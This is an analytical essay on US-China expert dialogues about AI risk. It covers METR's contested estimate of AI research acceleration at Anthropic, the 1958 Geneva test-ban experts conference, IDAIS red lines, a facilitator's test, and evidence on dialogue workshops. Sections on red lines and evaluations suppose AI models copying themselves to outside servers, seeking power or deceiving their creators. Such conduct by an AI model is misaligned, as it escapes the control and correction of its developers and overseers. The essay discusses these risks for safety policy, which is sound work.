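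Both companies also have to separate AI's contribution from other causes of acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A reader therefore can't settle the matter by studying the report more closely. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra adds that the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are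 missing too.

The published evidence is compatible with different conclusions. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would look much like Google. METR is more confident largely because of evidence it saw but can't show, and even its own team was not unanimous.

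The study still has some value. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic. It also kept the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions. But Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that METR acknowledged its criticism could affect future access. A Chinese scientist would have less reason than an American one to trust this arrangement, just as an American would have less reason to trust a Chinese evaluator whose report a Chinese company had edited.

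A fair joint summary in December 2026 might therefore read as follows. Both sides agree that AI does a growing share of the work at leading American companies, but they dispute whether Anthropic's overall progress has doubled or increased much less. Nobody outside a few companies knows which bottlenecks remain, and these two reports don't cover the pace at Chinese laboratories.

### Agreeing on what an answer would mean

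Anthropic's safety policy shows why a group should agree in advance, and in detail, on what a result would mean. As Cotra summarises it, the policy's threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But METR, working from the private version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better, according to Brinsa.

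METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

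Reasonable people could argue about each of these statements, because the threshold doesn't include a rule for treating uncertain estimates. American and Chinese scientists could avoid these arguments by adding one like the following.

| Speed-up in overall progress since an agreed date | What the group would recommend |
|---|---|
| Below 1.3 times | Repeat the measurement in a year |
| 1.3 to 2 times | Repeat it every three months, and prepare a way for the governments to warn each other |
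| Above 2 times | Ask both governments to discuss the result within a month |

The cut-offs are only illustrations. Whichever cut-offs are used, the rule must specify which part of an estimate counts. METR's central figure of 1.9 falls in the middle row, but its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well into the bottom row. People who worry more about missing a real acceleration than about a false alarm will want to use the upper end of the interval. This choice depends on values, so the participants should make it themselves rather than leave it to the statisticians.

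Each participant should also write down a prediction before the team starts, because people who don't can always claim afterward that they expected the result. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Having given a number, Greenblatt could see that METR's estimate was well above it.

### What secrecy rules out

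Commercial and legal obstacles make it hard for an American and a Chinese scientist to go through Anthropic's training records together. Under US export rules, telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in California. China also restricts the transfer of certain data and technologies. Published information is usually much safer to discuss, but the organisers should ask lawyers in both countries to check the study plan before anyone collects data.

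*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies two dangers that apply even when the law allows a discussion. Participants may spread knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are when its government would rather keep that secret. Discussing safety research can also be dangerous. For example, teaching a rival to train models on human feedback helps it make them more useful as well as easier to control.

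This rules out a joint inquiry into *why* progress in AI research has accelerated. A good answer would explain how to go faster, which is what Anthropic said it wanted to keep from competitors. Finding out *how much* progress has accelerated is less dangerous, and the parties could still study that together in several ways.

- **Public models only.** Both sides analyse the same published scores with methods they chose beforehand. This is cheap and anyone can check it, but it misses unreleased models, which made the difference in Anthropic's case.
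- **The same trial in both countries.** Researchers at universities in each country attempt the same set of public research tasks, with AI help on half of them, chosen at random. The team learns how much AI speeds up people's work without entering a company. It doesn't learn how much faster the companies' models improve.
- **Parallel inspections.** The group agrees on one protocol, and an evaluator in each country applies it to that country's companies. They report only which row of the agreed table each country falls in. Each side still has to trust the other's evaluator.
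- **A dated forecast.** People who disagree write questions that public events will answer within a year, such as how a named benchmark score will change. Nobody has to disclose anything, but a forecast can't show what caused the result.

Parallel inspections would come closest to answering the question, but they are also the easiest to fake. The seismologists first tested their instruments on background noise and chemical explosions, not nuclear ones. American and Chinese evaluators could start the same way, by applying the protocol together to an old open-weight model and its published training records. They could hide a few errors in the data to test whether the method detects them. Each side would learn whether the other's evaluators were competent before having to rely on their word about anything secret.

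Reporting only a row of the table limits what a rival learns but still reveals something. A government that hears "above 2 times" may decide to race harder. The participants should discuss this before they agree to measure anything, and either side may reasonably refuse.

None of this work fits into a two-and-a-half-day workshop. METR's study of one company took about 27 person-weeks, with staff who already knew the field and shared a language. During the workshop, participants can choose the question, name the experts, fill in the table and record their predictions. A small team with members from both countries can then work until the next meeting, and should send its draft to both co-chairs on the same day.

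## When technical talk helps and when it hides disagreement

Two delegations can agree on the findings of a joint study and still want opposite things. Suppose the study finds that AI research is going twice as fast as before. An American might conclude that Washington should protect its lead, while a Chinese colleague might conclude that Beijing should catch up before the gap becomes permanent. Scholars have argued for decades about whether technical talk brings rivals closer to a decision or helps them avoid one.

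### The case for starting with scientists

The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known case for experts. His *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject describes "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in some field. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical goal.

Governments turn to such people when they don't understand a problem, such as damage to the ozone layer. The experts explain its causes, which can change what a government thinks its interests are. If experts in two capitals give the same explanation, their governments may adopt similar policies without either feeling that it has given in. The shared standards matter most between rivals. Two seismologists from hostile states can disagree about a reading and still agree on what evidence would settle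 it. Haas also expects members, unlike lobbyists, to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes.

Nuclear arms control is an encouraging example. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a community of American experts played a key part in creating the idea of arms control that other countries came to share. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on the experts' theories and models. American negotiators used these ideas in talks with the Soviet Union, and Adler traces the later agreement limiting missile defences back to them. However, the ideas spread from one side to the other, rather than being worked out by the rivals together.

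Haas also accepted that the theory has limits, because how far governments follow experts still depends heavily on power. In one case from the same journal issue, experts seemed able to agree only on matters far from the political dispute. Most later research has focused on scientists, as Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. There is less evidence about the mix of researchers, company staff and former officials who attend AI dialogues.

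### The case against technical language

In the mid-1980s, the feminist scholar Carol Cohn took a summer course with American nuclear strategists and then spent a year among them. She liked many of them, but their language, which she called "technostrategic", alarmed her. Cohn (1987) recalls in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* that the strategists treated her as ignorant when she asked well-informed questions in plain English. When she learned the jargon they took her seriously, but she could no longer say what she wanted to. The word "peace", for example, marked a speaker as a soft-headed activist. The closest respectable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons.

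Cohn thought the weapons had become the subject of the theory, so plainer words would not have solved this. She quotes an argument that in a world of single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use two missiles to destroy one of the enemy's, so the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". That is true if one counts missiles, but the victim's country lies in ruins while the attacker's is untouched. When Cohn raised human consequences, the experts treated them as "separate questions" outside their field, though nobody called them invalid.

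The anthropologist James Ferguson found something similar in development projects in Lesotho. *The anti-politics machine* argues that agencies turned poverty and powerlessness, which are political, into "technical" problems for experts to solve. The projects regularly failed, yet they extended the reach of the state bureaucracy. In a 2013 interview with the journal Humanity, Ferguson said that asking why projects fail had not seemed very productive, and that it was better to ask what they were actually doing. A later article, *Can the anti-politics machine be dismantled?*, suggests that planners favour technical framings because they see politics as a source of uncertainty that can disrupt the project. Organisers of dialogues should find Ferguson's question uncomfortable, and they may recognise the planners' motive.

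Expert language can still be useful. Colleen Larkin, a nuclear scholar who read Cohn as a student, thinks that every field needs its own vocabulary and that most people in hers want to reduce nuclear dangers. But she admits in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025) that she has become impatient with outsiders who recoil from the jargon and then drop out of the conversation. She also recalls nuclear professionals nearly getting into a fistfight over the civilians who would die in a "limited" nuclear exchange, so the moral question evidently remained.

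### What the experts agreed in Geneva in 1958

The 1958 Conference of Experts is a good test of both arguments. Haas's argument implies that shared scientific standards helped the two sides agree and then deal with new evidence, while Cohn and Ferguson's implies that the technical agenda hid choices that resurfaced later.

Washington wanted scientists to establish whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban before diplomats negotiated one. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying that technical experts could not solve political problems. President Eisenhower replied that such studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that Moscow took this to mean that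 a treaty would follow, while Washington meant that the talks would show whether a treaty was feasible. The Americans sent scientists, with three fairly junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat.

The American delegation was more political than it appeared. At a planning meeting in May, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the delegation would need considerable political guidance, according to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. At the same meeting, one official thought it better to choose a chairman known to favour a test ban, so that Moscow could not blame a failure on the choice. In June, Dulles told the delegation's members that their task was "purely technical", according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

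Eight countries, four from each side, held 30 sessions in July and August. They agreed on how to use sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and ground tremors to detect explosions. They also recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. The network would recognize about 90% of earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton underground explosion (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained tremors a year that might be secret tests, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

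*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (Scoville, 1959), an inside account by Herbert Scoville of the CIA, supports Haas in several places. Scoville describes how Soviet scientists proposed optimistic ranges for detecting sound waves. Three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations and showed that the real ranges were much shorter, and the Soviets accepted nearly all of the Western draft. Many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow planned to cheat, but Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed it with had changed their mind by the end.

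### The political questions inside the technical ones

The number of posts depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify, so it was not only an engineering question. The Americans calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts, while the Soviets had proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British, suggested the compromise, which raised the threshold to five kilotons. Scientists could work out what each network would miss, but not how much a government should be willing to miss. According to Richards and Zavales, the question becomes political when people move from measuring a capability to calling it acceptable.

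The other disputes were similar. Soviet experts insisted for weeks that collecting debris on the ground was reliable and aircraft were unnecessary. Scoville thought their technical case was poor and that their real worry was spying from the air. The Soviet experts eventually accepted flights by the inspected country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board. The Soviet government also accepted control posts, which meant foreign staff at 15 to 20 sites inside the country, with at least 30 people at each.

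The experts agreed that inspections would be necessary but not on who could order one. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Their final report nonetheless called the network "a workable and effective control system". A reader could easily have missed that two governments might mean quite different things by "workable".

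### How new data reopened the agreement

The experts had based their conclusions about underground explosions on a single test. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more, and in January 1959 its negotiators announced that small explosions were much harder to identify than the conference had thought. The same network might identify only explosions of at least 20 kilotons, instead of five. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, but Soviet scientists attended new talks that November.

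The American government's instructions to these scientists included updating the estimates, while the Soviet government's instructions excluded it. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet experts, treated the 1958 report almost as a binding contract. His team rejected the new data partly because the American seismographs differed from the type specified in the report. The Americans replied that no existing instrument met that specification.

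The most important argument was about how strong a tremor an explosion of a given size produces. The Soviets left out measurements from smaller explosions and from stations at distances where seismic waves arrive weakly. They had a reasonable scientific case for excluding those distances, but the Americans insisted on using all the data. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the Americans put the magnitude at 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviets at 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The table shows the results of both formulas.

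| Size of explosion | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The formulas give similar results for large explosions but not for small ones. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, a difference of half a unit of magnitude greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a small explosion. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. The estimate from the 1958 conference had been 10,000.

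Barth concludes that each scientist's position matched his nationality perfectly, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to ban tests. This counts against the hopeful view, since the two sides had the same data and much the same training. Haas could answer that people who don't share standards of evidence aren't an epistemic community. But then an organiser can't use the theory to predict whether a group of scientists will behave like one.

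The scientists may well have believed their arguments rather than making them on instruction. Barth found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved theirs. Hans Bethe, an American physicist, openly supported arms control, yet he helped present the theory behind muffling a test in a large cavity, which made a ban much harder to defend. He was apparently willing to follow the physics even when it went against his political hopes.

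Later research showed that the American estimates had been far too pessimistic. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. But the cavity theory was largely sound, although experiments in 1960 suggested a smaller effect than its inventors had claimed.

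Better data might not have saved the treaty, because the two sides still disagreed about inspections after agreeing on a technical limit. In March 1960 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. A year later the United States was still asking for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was offering three. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

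The conference was still worth holding. Diplomats began negotiating ten weeks after it ended, and the dispute led to the seismology funding that eventually made verification possible. The conference report would have been safer if it had set a date for reviewing the estimates and stated plainly that the experts had not decided how much undetected cheating was tolerable.

### The official AI talks of May 2024

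American and Chinese officials again came with different agendas when they met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

Commentators usually describe this as a mismatch of people. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the mismatch pulled the discussion towards politics and trade, and advise both countries to send senior officials together with real technical experts. That is sensible, but each government had probably sent the right people for the conversation it wanted. If China had sent engineers, they might have agreed with the Americans on how to test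 a model, but the Chinese government would still have wanted the chips.

These are American accounts, and they disagree about the subject of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI. A Chinese participant might well reply that export controls were the main issue and that the Americans were the ones avoiding it.

### What the International Dialogues on AI Safety settle

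Scientists have agreed on much more when meeting without their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have held five sessions since October 2023, near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Signatories of their statements include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

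In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises them as ruling out systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. China Focus also lists helping to develop weapons. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the scientists' meeting in Venice that September, asks states to prepare for emergencies, support research on verification, and make developers show that their systems will not cross red lines such as these.

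The statements show that eminent scientists from both countries consider these dangers real and want governments to act. This makes it harder for either government to dismiss the subject as a foreign trick. But the statements leave open several questions a government would need answered before signing anything.

The red line on self-improvement is an example. American companies that already use AI to help build its successors would presumably say that people are still in charge, which raises the question of how much human direction makes an improvement no longer "autonomous". The Venice text also has developers report to their own country's authorities, so each government would judge its own companies. Noema reports that the text suggests countries could enforce common standards by making market access depend on compliance. Between two countries that already restrict each other's technology,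 this would be a trade dispute as well as a safety measure.

Agreement was probably easier because the people most likely to object were absent. Scientists who give up several days to discuss extreme risks are likely to take those risks seriously already. China Focus argues that researchers in unofficial dialogues have little contact with the Washington specialists in security competition who brief Congress. Those specialists would have asked how the red lines would affect the American lead. Chinese institutions are closer to the state, which gives their members more influence at home but makes it harder for foreigners to know whose view they are hearing.

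Governments' priorities may also differ from those of other groups. Before a UN dialogue on AI in 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group that put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Scientists at a meeting can therefore reach a genuine consensus on a question that ministers don't consider the most urgent.

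### Keeping official talks narrow

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a narrow scope for the official dialogue that the two presidents announced in May 2026. Technical experts from government agencies would exchange methods, without bargaining, for handling a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, unreliable systems that damage critical infrastructure, and AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The two sides could discuss red lines later, once they trust each other a little more. The agenda would exclude export controls, limits on open models, and Chinese access to American models.

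Singer also recommends a narrow agenda, starting with how to test models, and rejects any deal that trades chips for safety. He sees better prospects than in 2024 because China has invested more in the subject. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

Other Americans want more from the talks. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a way to manage crises, including agreed red lines, and the former Biden official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would place some limits on Chinese development. The narrow version seems the best way to begin, since both governments could use a better test without trusting each other. But a short agenda is also a political decision, because it leaves out the chip controls that matter most to many Chinese participants, just as Cohn's strategists left out questions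 they considered separate. MacCarthy and Schonander partly balance this by telling Washington not to use the talks against China's open models.

Kimmel warns that either government may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue makes it look responsible, gives it something to announce at a summit or delays binding rules. Organisers should therefore apply Ferguson's question here too, and check from time to time whether the meetings are producing anything other than further meetings.

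### A test for facilitators

Joint fact-finding includes a private question about whether a result would change anything. A facilitator can put this question to the whole group: "Suppose we had an answer tomorrow that you all trusted. What would you advise your government to do?" The answers show whether a technical item contains a political disagreement. The procedure takes about 25 minutes with consecutive interpretation.

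1. Write the technical point as a question with two or three possible answers.
2. Give everyone five minutes to write down what they would recommend for each answer.
3. Let each side report its range of recommendations for five minutes, without debate.
4. Compare them.

| What the recommendations show | What the facilitator should do |
|---|---|
| Both sides would act on the answer, in compatible ways | Continue with the technical work |
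| The sides would act in conflicting ways | Name the political question in one neutral sentence and decide what to do with it |
| Nobody would change their advice, whatever the answer | Ask what the real obstacle is |

If the recommendations conflict, the group has three choices.

Taking up the political question makes sense if the participants know enough about it and are allowed to discuss it. It should have its own session, so that nobody has to argue about it by disputing statistics.

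When a technical result doesn't settle a question, the facilitator openly sets the question aside, writing it on a list in both languages and noting who could deal with it. Export controls, for example, might go to the economic talks where officials already discuss them. Anyone summarizing the meeting should say that the technical result doesn't settle the question.

The group should stop discussing an item if one side would mainly use the answer against the other, or if a joint statement would make outsiders think the two sides agree when they don't.

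If the test had been used in 1958, the Soviets would probably have answered "sign a permanent ban" and the Americans would probably have given several answers. Dulles thought a network with a 50–75% chance of detecting a violation might be enough to deter Moscow, while the physicist Edward Teller wanted to keep testing anyway. The neutral sentence might have been, "What chance of catching a violation is enough?" The scientists could not have answered for their governments, but they could have sent that question to the diplomats with their report.

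### Applying the test to red lines

Countries agree easily on a red line when each would respect it whatever the other did. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi about human control over the use of nuclear weapons was an example. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for it.

Autonomous copying is a harder case. Suppose American and Chinese scientists agree that a model crosses a red line if it copies itself to an outside server even once in 100 supervised trials. The Americans might advise their government to block the model's release and to expect China to do the same, even for open-weight models. The Chinese might advise their government to order repairs to the model and to ask that Chinese experts check the American results. Both groups accept the red line, but they disagree about what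 should happen when a model crosses it.

The facilitator could phrase the political question as "Must one country stop if the other does not, and who checks?" Participants can usefully discuss who might do the checking, but only governments can promise to stop, so the question of stopping belongs on the parked list. If the group publishes the red line anyway, it should add that its members have not agreed on what should happen when a model crosses it.

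### Applying it to model evaluations

Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are a good early topic. If a reliable test showed that an unreleased model gave terrorists substantial help, advisers on both sides would probably want the developer to fix it before release. They can therefore compare how they design such tests and organise "red teams", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not have them share the prompts that extract dangerous information, or the specialist knowledge that goes into the tests.

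Cyber evaluations are more divisive, as the reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. It then gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, but none were in China, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a request from a Chinese think tank. The US government was restricting a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

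American and Chinese scientists could agree completely about what such a model can do and still disagree about the political question of who may use a dangerous model for defence. The Americans might advise their government to keep it away from China, while the Chinese might ask for access to protect their own hospitals and banks. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access is too sensitive in Washington even to be on the agenda of official talks. An unofficial workshop should at least put Chinese access on the parked list, since Chinese participants will be thinking about it whenever someone praises a new evaluation.

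### When the test misleads

Participants may not know what their governments would do, so the question is about what they themselves would advise. They may also answer strategically, inventing a conflict to keep a subject off the agenda or hiding one to get a joint statement. Asking what would happen under each possible answer makes this a little harder, because they have to keep several replies consistent.

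A facilitator can also overuse the test. Almost any measurement could affect some policy, and a group that stops to examine every one will struggle to finish a technical discussion. The test is best saved for items about to go into a joint statement, and for moments when someone uses a word such as "adequate", "acceptable" or "safe enough".

Technical work can sometimes continue despite conflicting advice. Two countries can improve the same test and use it for different purposes, as long as neither misleads the other about what it intends. The specialists may all overlook a consequence that someone from another field would notice, so it helps to include one or two people from other fields and ask them early who would gain and who would be hurt if the group's proposals were adopted.

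## Judging whether a workshop worked

A facilitator can check in 25 minutes whether there is a political disagreement behind a technical item. Finding out whether the workshop did any good takes far longer, and many organisers never try. They may have warm letters from participants, a list of ideas, and a record of an official later using a phrase similar to one from the workshop. These are worth keeping, but each is evidence of something different.

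According to Rouhana, organisers would have to show that the method produces the intended change in participants, that participants keep that change and pass it on at home, and that the result alters the conflict.

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. After Moldova's brief civil war with its breakaway region of Transdniestria, academics from the University of Kent and their partners held seven workshops for influential people from both sides between 1993 and 2000. According to Fisher and colleagues, the later meetings produced a plan for two equal states under one constitution, and in 2000 representatives of both sides accepted a memorandum containing it. The participants had carried an idea into official talks, but neither side ratified the memorandum and the dispute went on.

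### What happens when participants go home

According to Rouhana, participants should leave with some new options and an understanding that the other side has factions, what it needs and what limits its leaders. Many participants had stopped seeing the enemy as a monster long before they were invited, so an organiser who measures sympathy only at the end will credit the workshop with sympathy they already had.

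Learning also fades. At each meeting of the continuing Israeli-Palestinian groups that Rouhana helped run, members showed signs that they could not always use earlier insights to interpret new events, especially when relations between the two peoples were bad. At home they had heard only their own side's explanation of each event. Similarly, an American who returns from a workshop on AI might spend the next month reading that Chinese companies have stolen American models, with nobody from the Chinese delegation there to give another account. Washington made that accusation in the summer of 2026, according to NPR.

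Other participants remember what they learned but keep quiet, because colleagues may accuse them of siding with the enemy. Rouhana notes that some do speak, but add so many qualifications that the idea loses most of its force.

### Why organisers overestimate their influence

Organisers have reason to think well of their work, since their reputations depend on it and they have to justify the money. Rouhana thinks the errors that come from an organiser's limited view of the conflict are harder to correct. Participants take part in many activities connected with the conflict, but the workshop may be the organiser's main one and almost their only view of it. An organiser who has watched eight people learn to trust each other may then report that the workshop built trust between two nations.

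Organisers also exaggerate how much influence their participants have. A workshop has perhaps four to eight people from each side, while thousands of others could influence the same governments. Participants are not reliable judges either, because people who have given up several weekends want to believe the time was well spent.

In *Evaluating the contributions of interactive problem solving*, Kelman (2008) suggested checking the process link by link. The nine links are the choice of participants, their commitment, a less adversarial discussion, changed attitudes, changed political behaviour, transfer to other people, a changed political atmosphere, influence on decision makers, and the content of any agreement. Organisers can observe only the early links directly. If each link independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). Real links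 are not independent, and an idea can skip some of them, but the calculation shows how the process can fail even when each link is likely to hold.

A workshop can also have effects that nobody notices for years. Rouhana points out that the stronger side may dismiss a fair idea until the balance of power changes, and quotes the political scientist Alexander George, who called such ideas a capital investment. This is plausible, but the organisers of any failed workshop could use it as an excuse. Organisers who expect a delayed effect should write down the idea, the date, and the circumstances in which they think governments will want it.

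### What controlled studies have found

Hundreds of dialogue programmes run every year, but Bruneau and Saxe (2012) found few scientific studies of whether they work. The effects in their own Middle East experiment had faded within a week.

Cross and Rosenthal (1999), in *Three Models of Conflict Resolution*, compared Kelman's method, interactive problem solving, with two kinds of bargaining. These were distributive bargaining, in which each side tries to get the larger share of something fixed, and integrative bargaining, which looks for trades that benefit both. Jewish and Arab students discussed the dispute over Jerusalem in mixed pairs, with each pair using one of the three methods. As Cross and Rosenthal had predicted, the students who used interactive problem solving ended up the least pessimistic about the conflict, and their attitudes towards the other group improved the most.

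This is the most direct evidence that the method itself matters, because people in all three conditions met someone from the other side and talked about the same dispute. However, it covers only attitudes and expectations. It does not show that problem solving produces better ideas or that participants pass them on, since the students had no ministry to report to. Those willing to discuss Jerusalem with a stranger from the other community may also have been easier to win over than most people.

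Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, studied whether the effects of a workshop last. They compared people who had attended a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, during the long conflict there, with two groups who had not. A year later, the participants still showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group. They also gave more money to help poor children from that group, which is more convincing than a questionnaire because it cost them something.

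But people who choose to attend a peace workshop, or whose teachers choose them, may have been more generous to begin with. A comparison group rules this out only if people are assigned to the workshop at random. Also, a young Sri Lankan can give money to poor children without government approval, but an AI researcher who wants to change a policy on incident reports has to persuade people who may object.

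Randomised studies of real programmes in conflict zones are rare, and their results are less encouraging. *Estimating the effect of intergroup contact over years* (Asimovic, Ditlmann and Samii, 2024) examined a sports league for Jewish and Arab children in Israel. When there were more applicants than places, a lottery decided who got in, and the rest went on a waiting list. The 138 children in the trial were mostly aged 10 to 13, and those who got in had about five to eight joint practices with a team from the other community. A survey about seven months later did not confirm that the league had improved attitudes or made children more willing to challenge hostile behaviour by their own group.

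The trial could easily have missed a real benefit smaller than about 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, a study of *N* people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 × √(4/*N*) standard deviations, which is 0.48 for the trial's 138 children. Asimovic and colleagues also combined the trial with surveys of 645 participants and estimated that several years in the league helped Jewish boys in particular. They assumed that children who stayed for years did not differ in some hidden way from those in the trial.

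They also looked at earlier research on contact between hostile groups. A famous review of 515 studies concluded that contact reduces prejudice, but under 3% of those studies involved groups in conflict. A later review of real-world programmes found only 11 samples from conflict settings. More than a third of the effects measured in those samples were zero or negative, and none of the studies was randomised. Fisher and colleagues report that in a later randomised experiment in Nigeria, contact barely changed prejudice, though people in mixed classes discriminated less.

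Outside events can have a larger effect than the programme itself. Rouhana describes a study by Bargal and Bar that compared Arab and Jewish pupils who attended workshops with pupils who had not, each year from 1984 to 1988. Attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others, and Bargal and Bar suspected that political events explained more of this than the workshops did. An AI dialogue held just after a friendly summit may likewise seem more effective than it was.

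### The reviews and their doubts

Fisher and colleagues reviewed the evidence on dialogue for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) in 2023. They found that most programmes seem to improve participants' understanding and feelings, and usually increase empathy and trust. Findings differ on whether these gains last, and in some studies they reversed after people went home, particularly if the conflict continued. Evidence on whether ideas from the dialogues reach policy comes mostly from single case studies.

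The review also sets out a contingency model, a guide that matches the kind of dialogue to the state of the conflict.

| Stage of conflict | How the sides behave | Official step | Unofficial dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | They debate, with some trust and respect | Negotiation | Conversations to improve understanding |
| Polarisation | They talk less directly and rely on stereotypes | Mediation without pressure | Problem solving |
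| Segregation | They make threats and have little direct contact | Mediation backed by pressure | Problem solving |
| Destruction | They attack each other | Peacekeeping | Dialogue about injustice and deep disagreements |

The United States and China don't fit neatly into one row. Their governments threaten sanctions over AI, but their presidents still meet. The model recommends problem solving for both middle stages, but this is weak support for holding a workshop. Fisher helped create the original model, which the review adapts to violent conflicts between identity groups, and Fisher and colleagues themselves say that the model rests more on the claims made for each kind of dialogue than on solid evidence. They call some of the evidence dubious and want others to test the model. Their conclusion that there is "adequate evidence" for problem-solving dialogue seems generous, given how few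 controlled studies they found.

In an earlier, larger study for USIP, Nike Carstarphen and Ilana Shapiro (2016) reviewed over 100 dialogues that the institute had funded, asking how effects on participants spread to other people, practices and policies. Fisher and colleagues report that more than half of the projects concentrated on relationships, and a little over 30% aimed to produce proposals for official talks. Funding had shifted towards grassroots leaders and away from changing institutions. We could learn little about a dialogue among AI experts from a success rate for all these projects, since most of them had different aims.

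The more useful findings are about when transfer happens. Organisers usually want participants who are close to decision makers, but Fisher and colleagues cite Herman Kraft's warning that this closeness leaves participants less free to criticise. David Capie, who studied dialogues in Southeast Asia, found transfer most likely when circumstances were changing and officials were looking for new ideas. Esra Cuhadar, who co-wrote the review, compared four Israeli-Palestinian dialogues and found that ideas tended to fail if they reached only one of the two governments, even when the participants were well connected.

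### Who carried what to whom

To test a claim that a workshop influenced a later agreement, an evaluator has to find out who took which idea to which official, what the official did with it, and whether the same thing would probably have happened without the workshop.

Kelman claimed that the workshops contributed to the 1993 Oslo agreement in three ways: they prepared people to negotiate, supplied information and ideas, and created a political atmosphere in which the two sides were open to a new relationship. Demirdöğen accepts this and says the workshops laid the groundwork for the agreement. The participants were well placed. Before Israel officially dealt with the PLO, a PLO member sat in Kelman and Rouhana's workshop with Israeli members of parliament, a former ambassador and a future minister.

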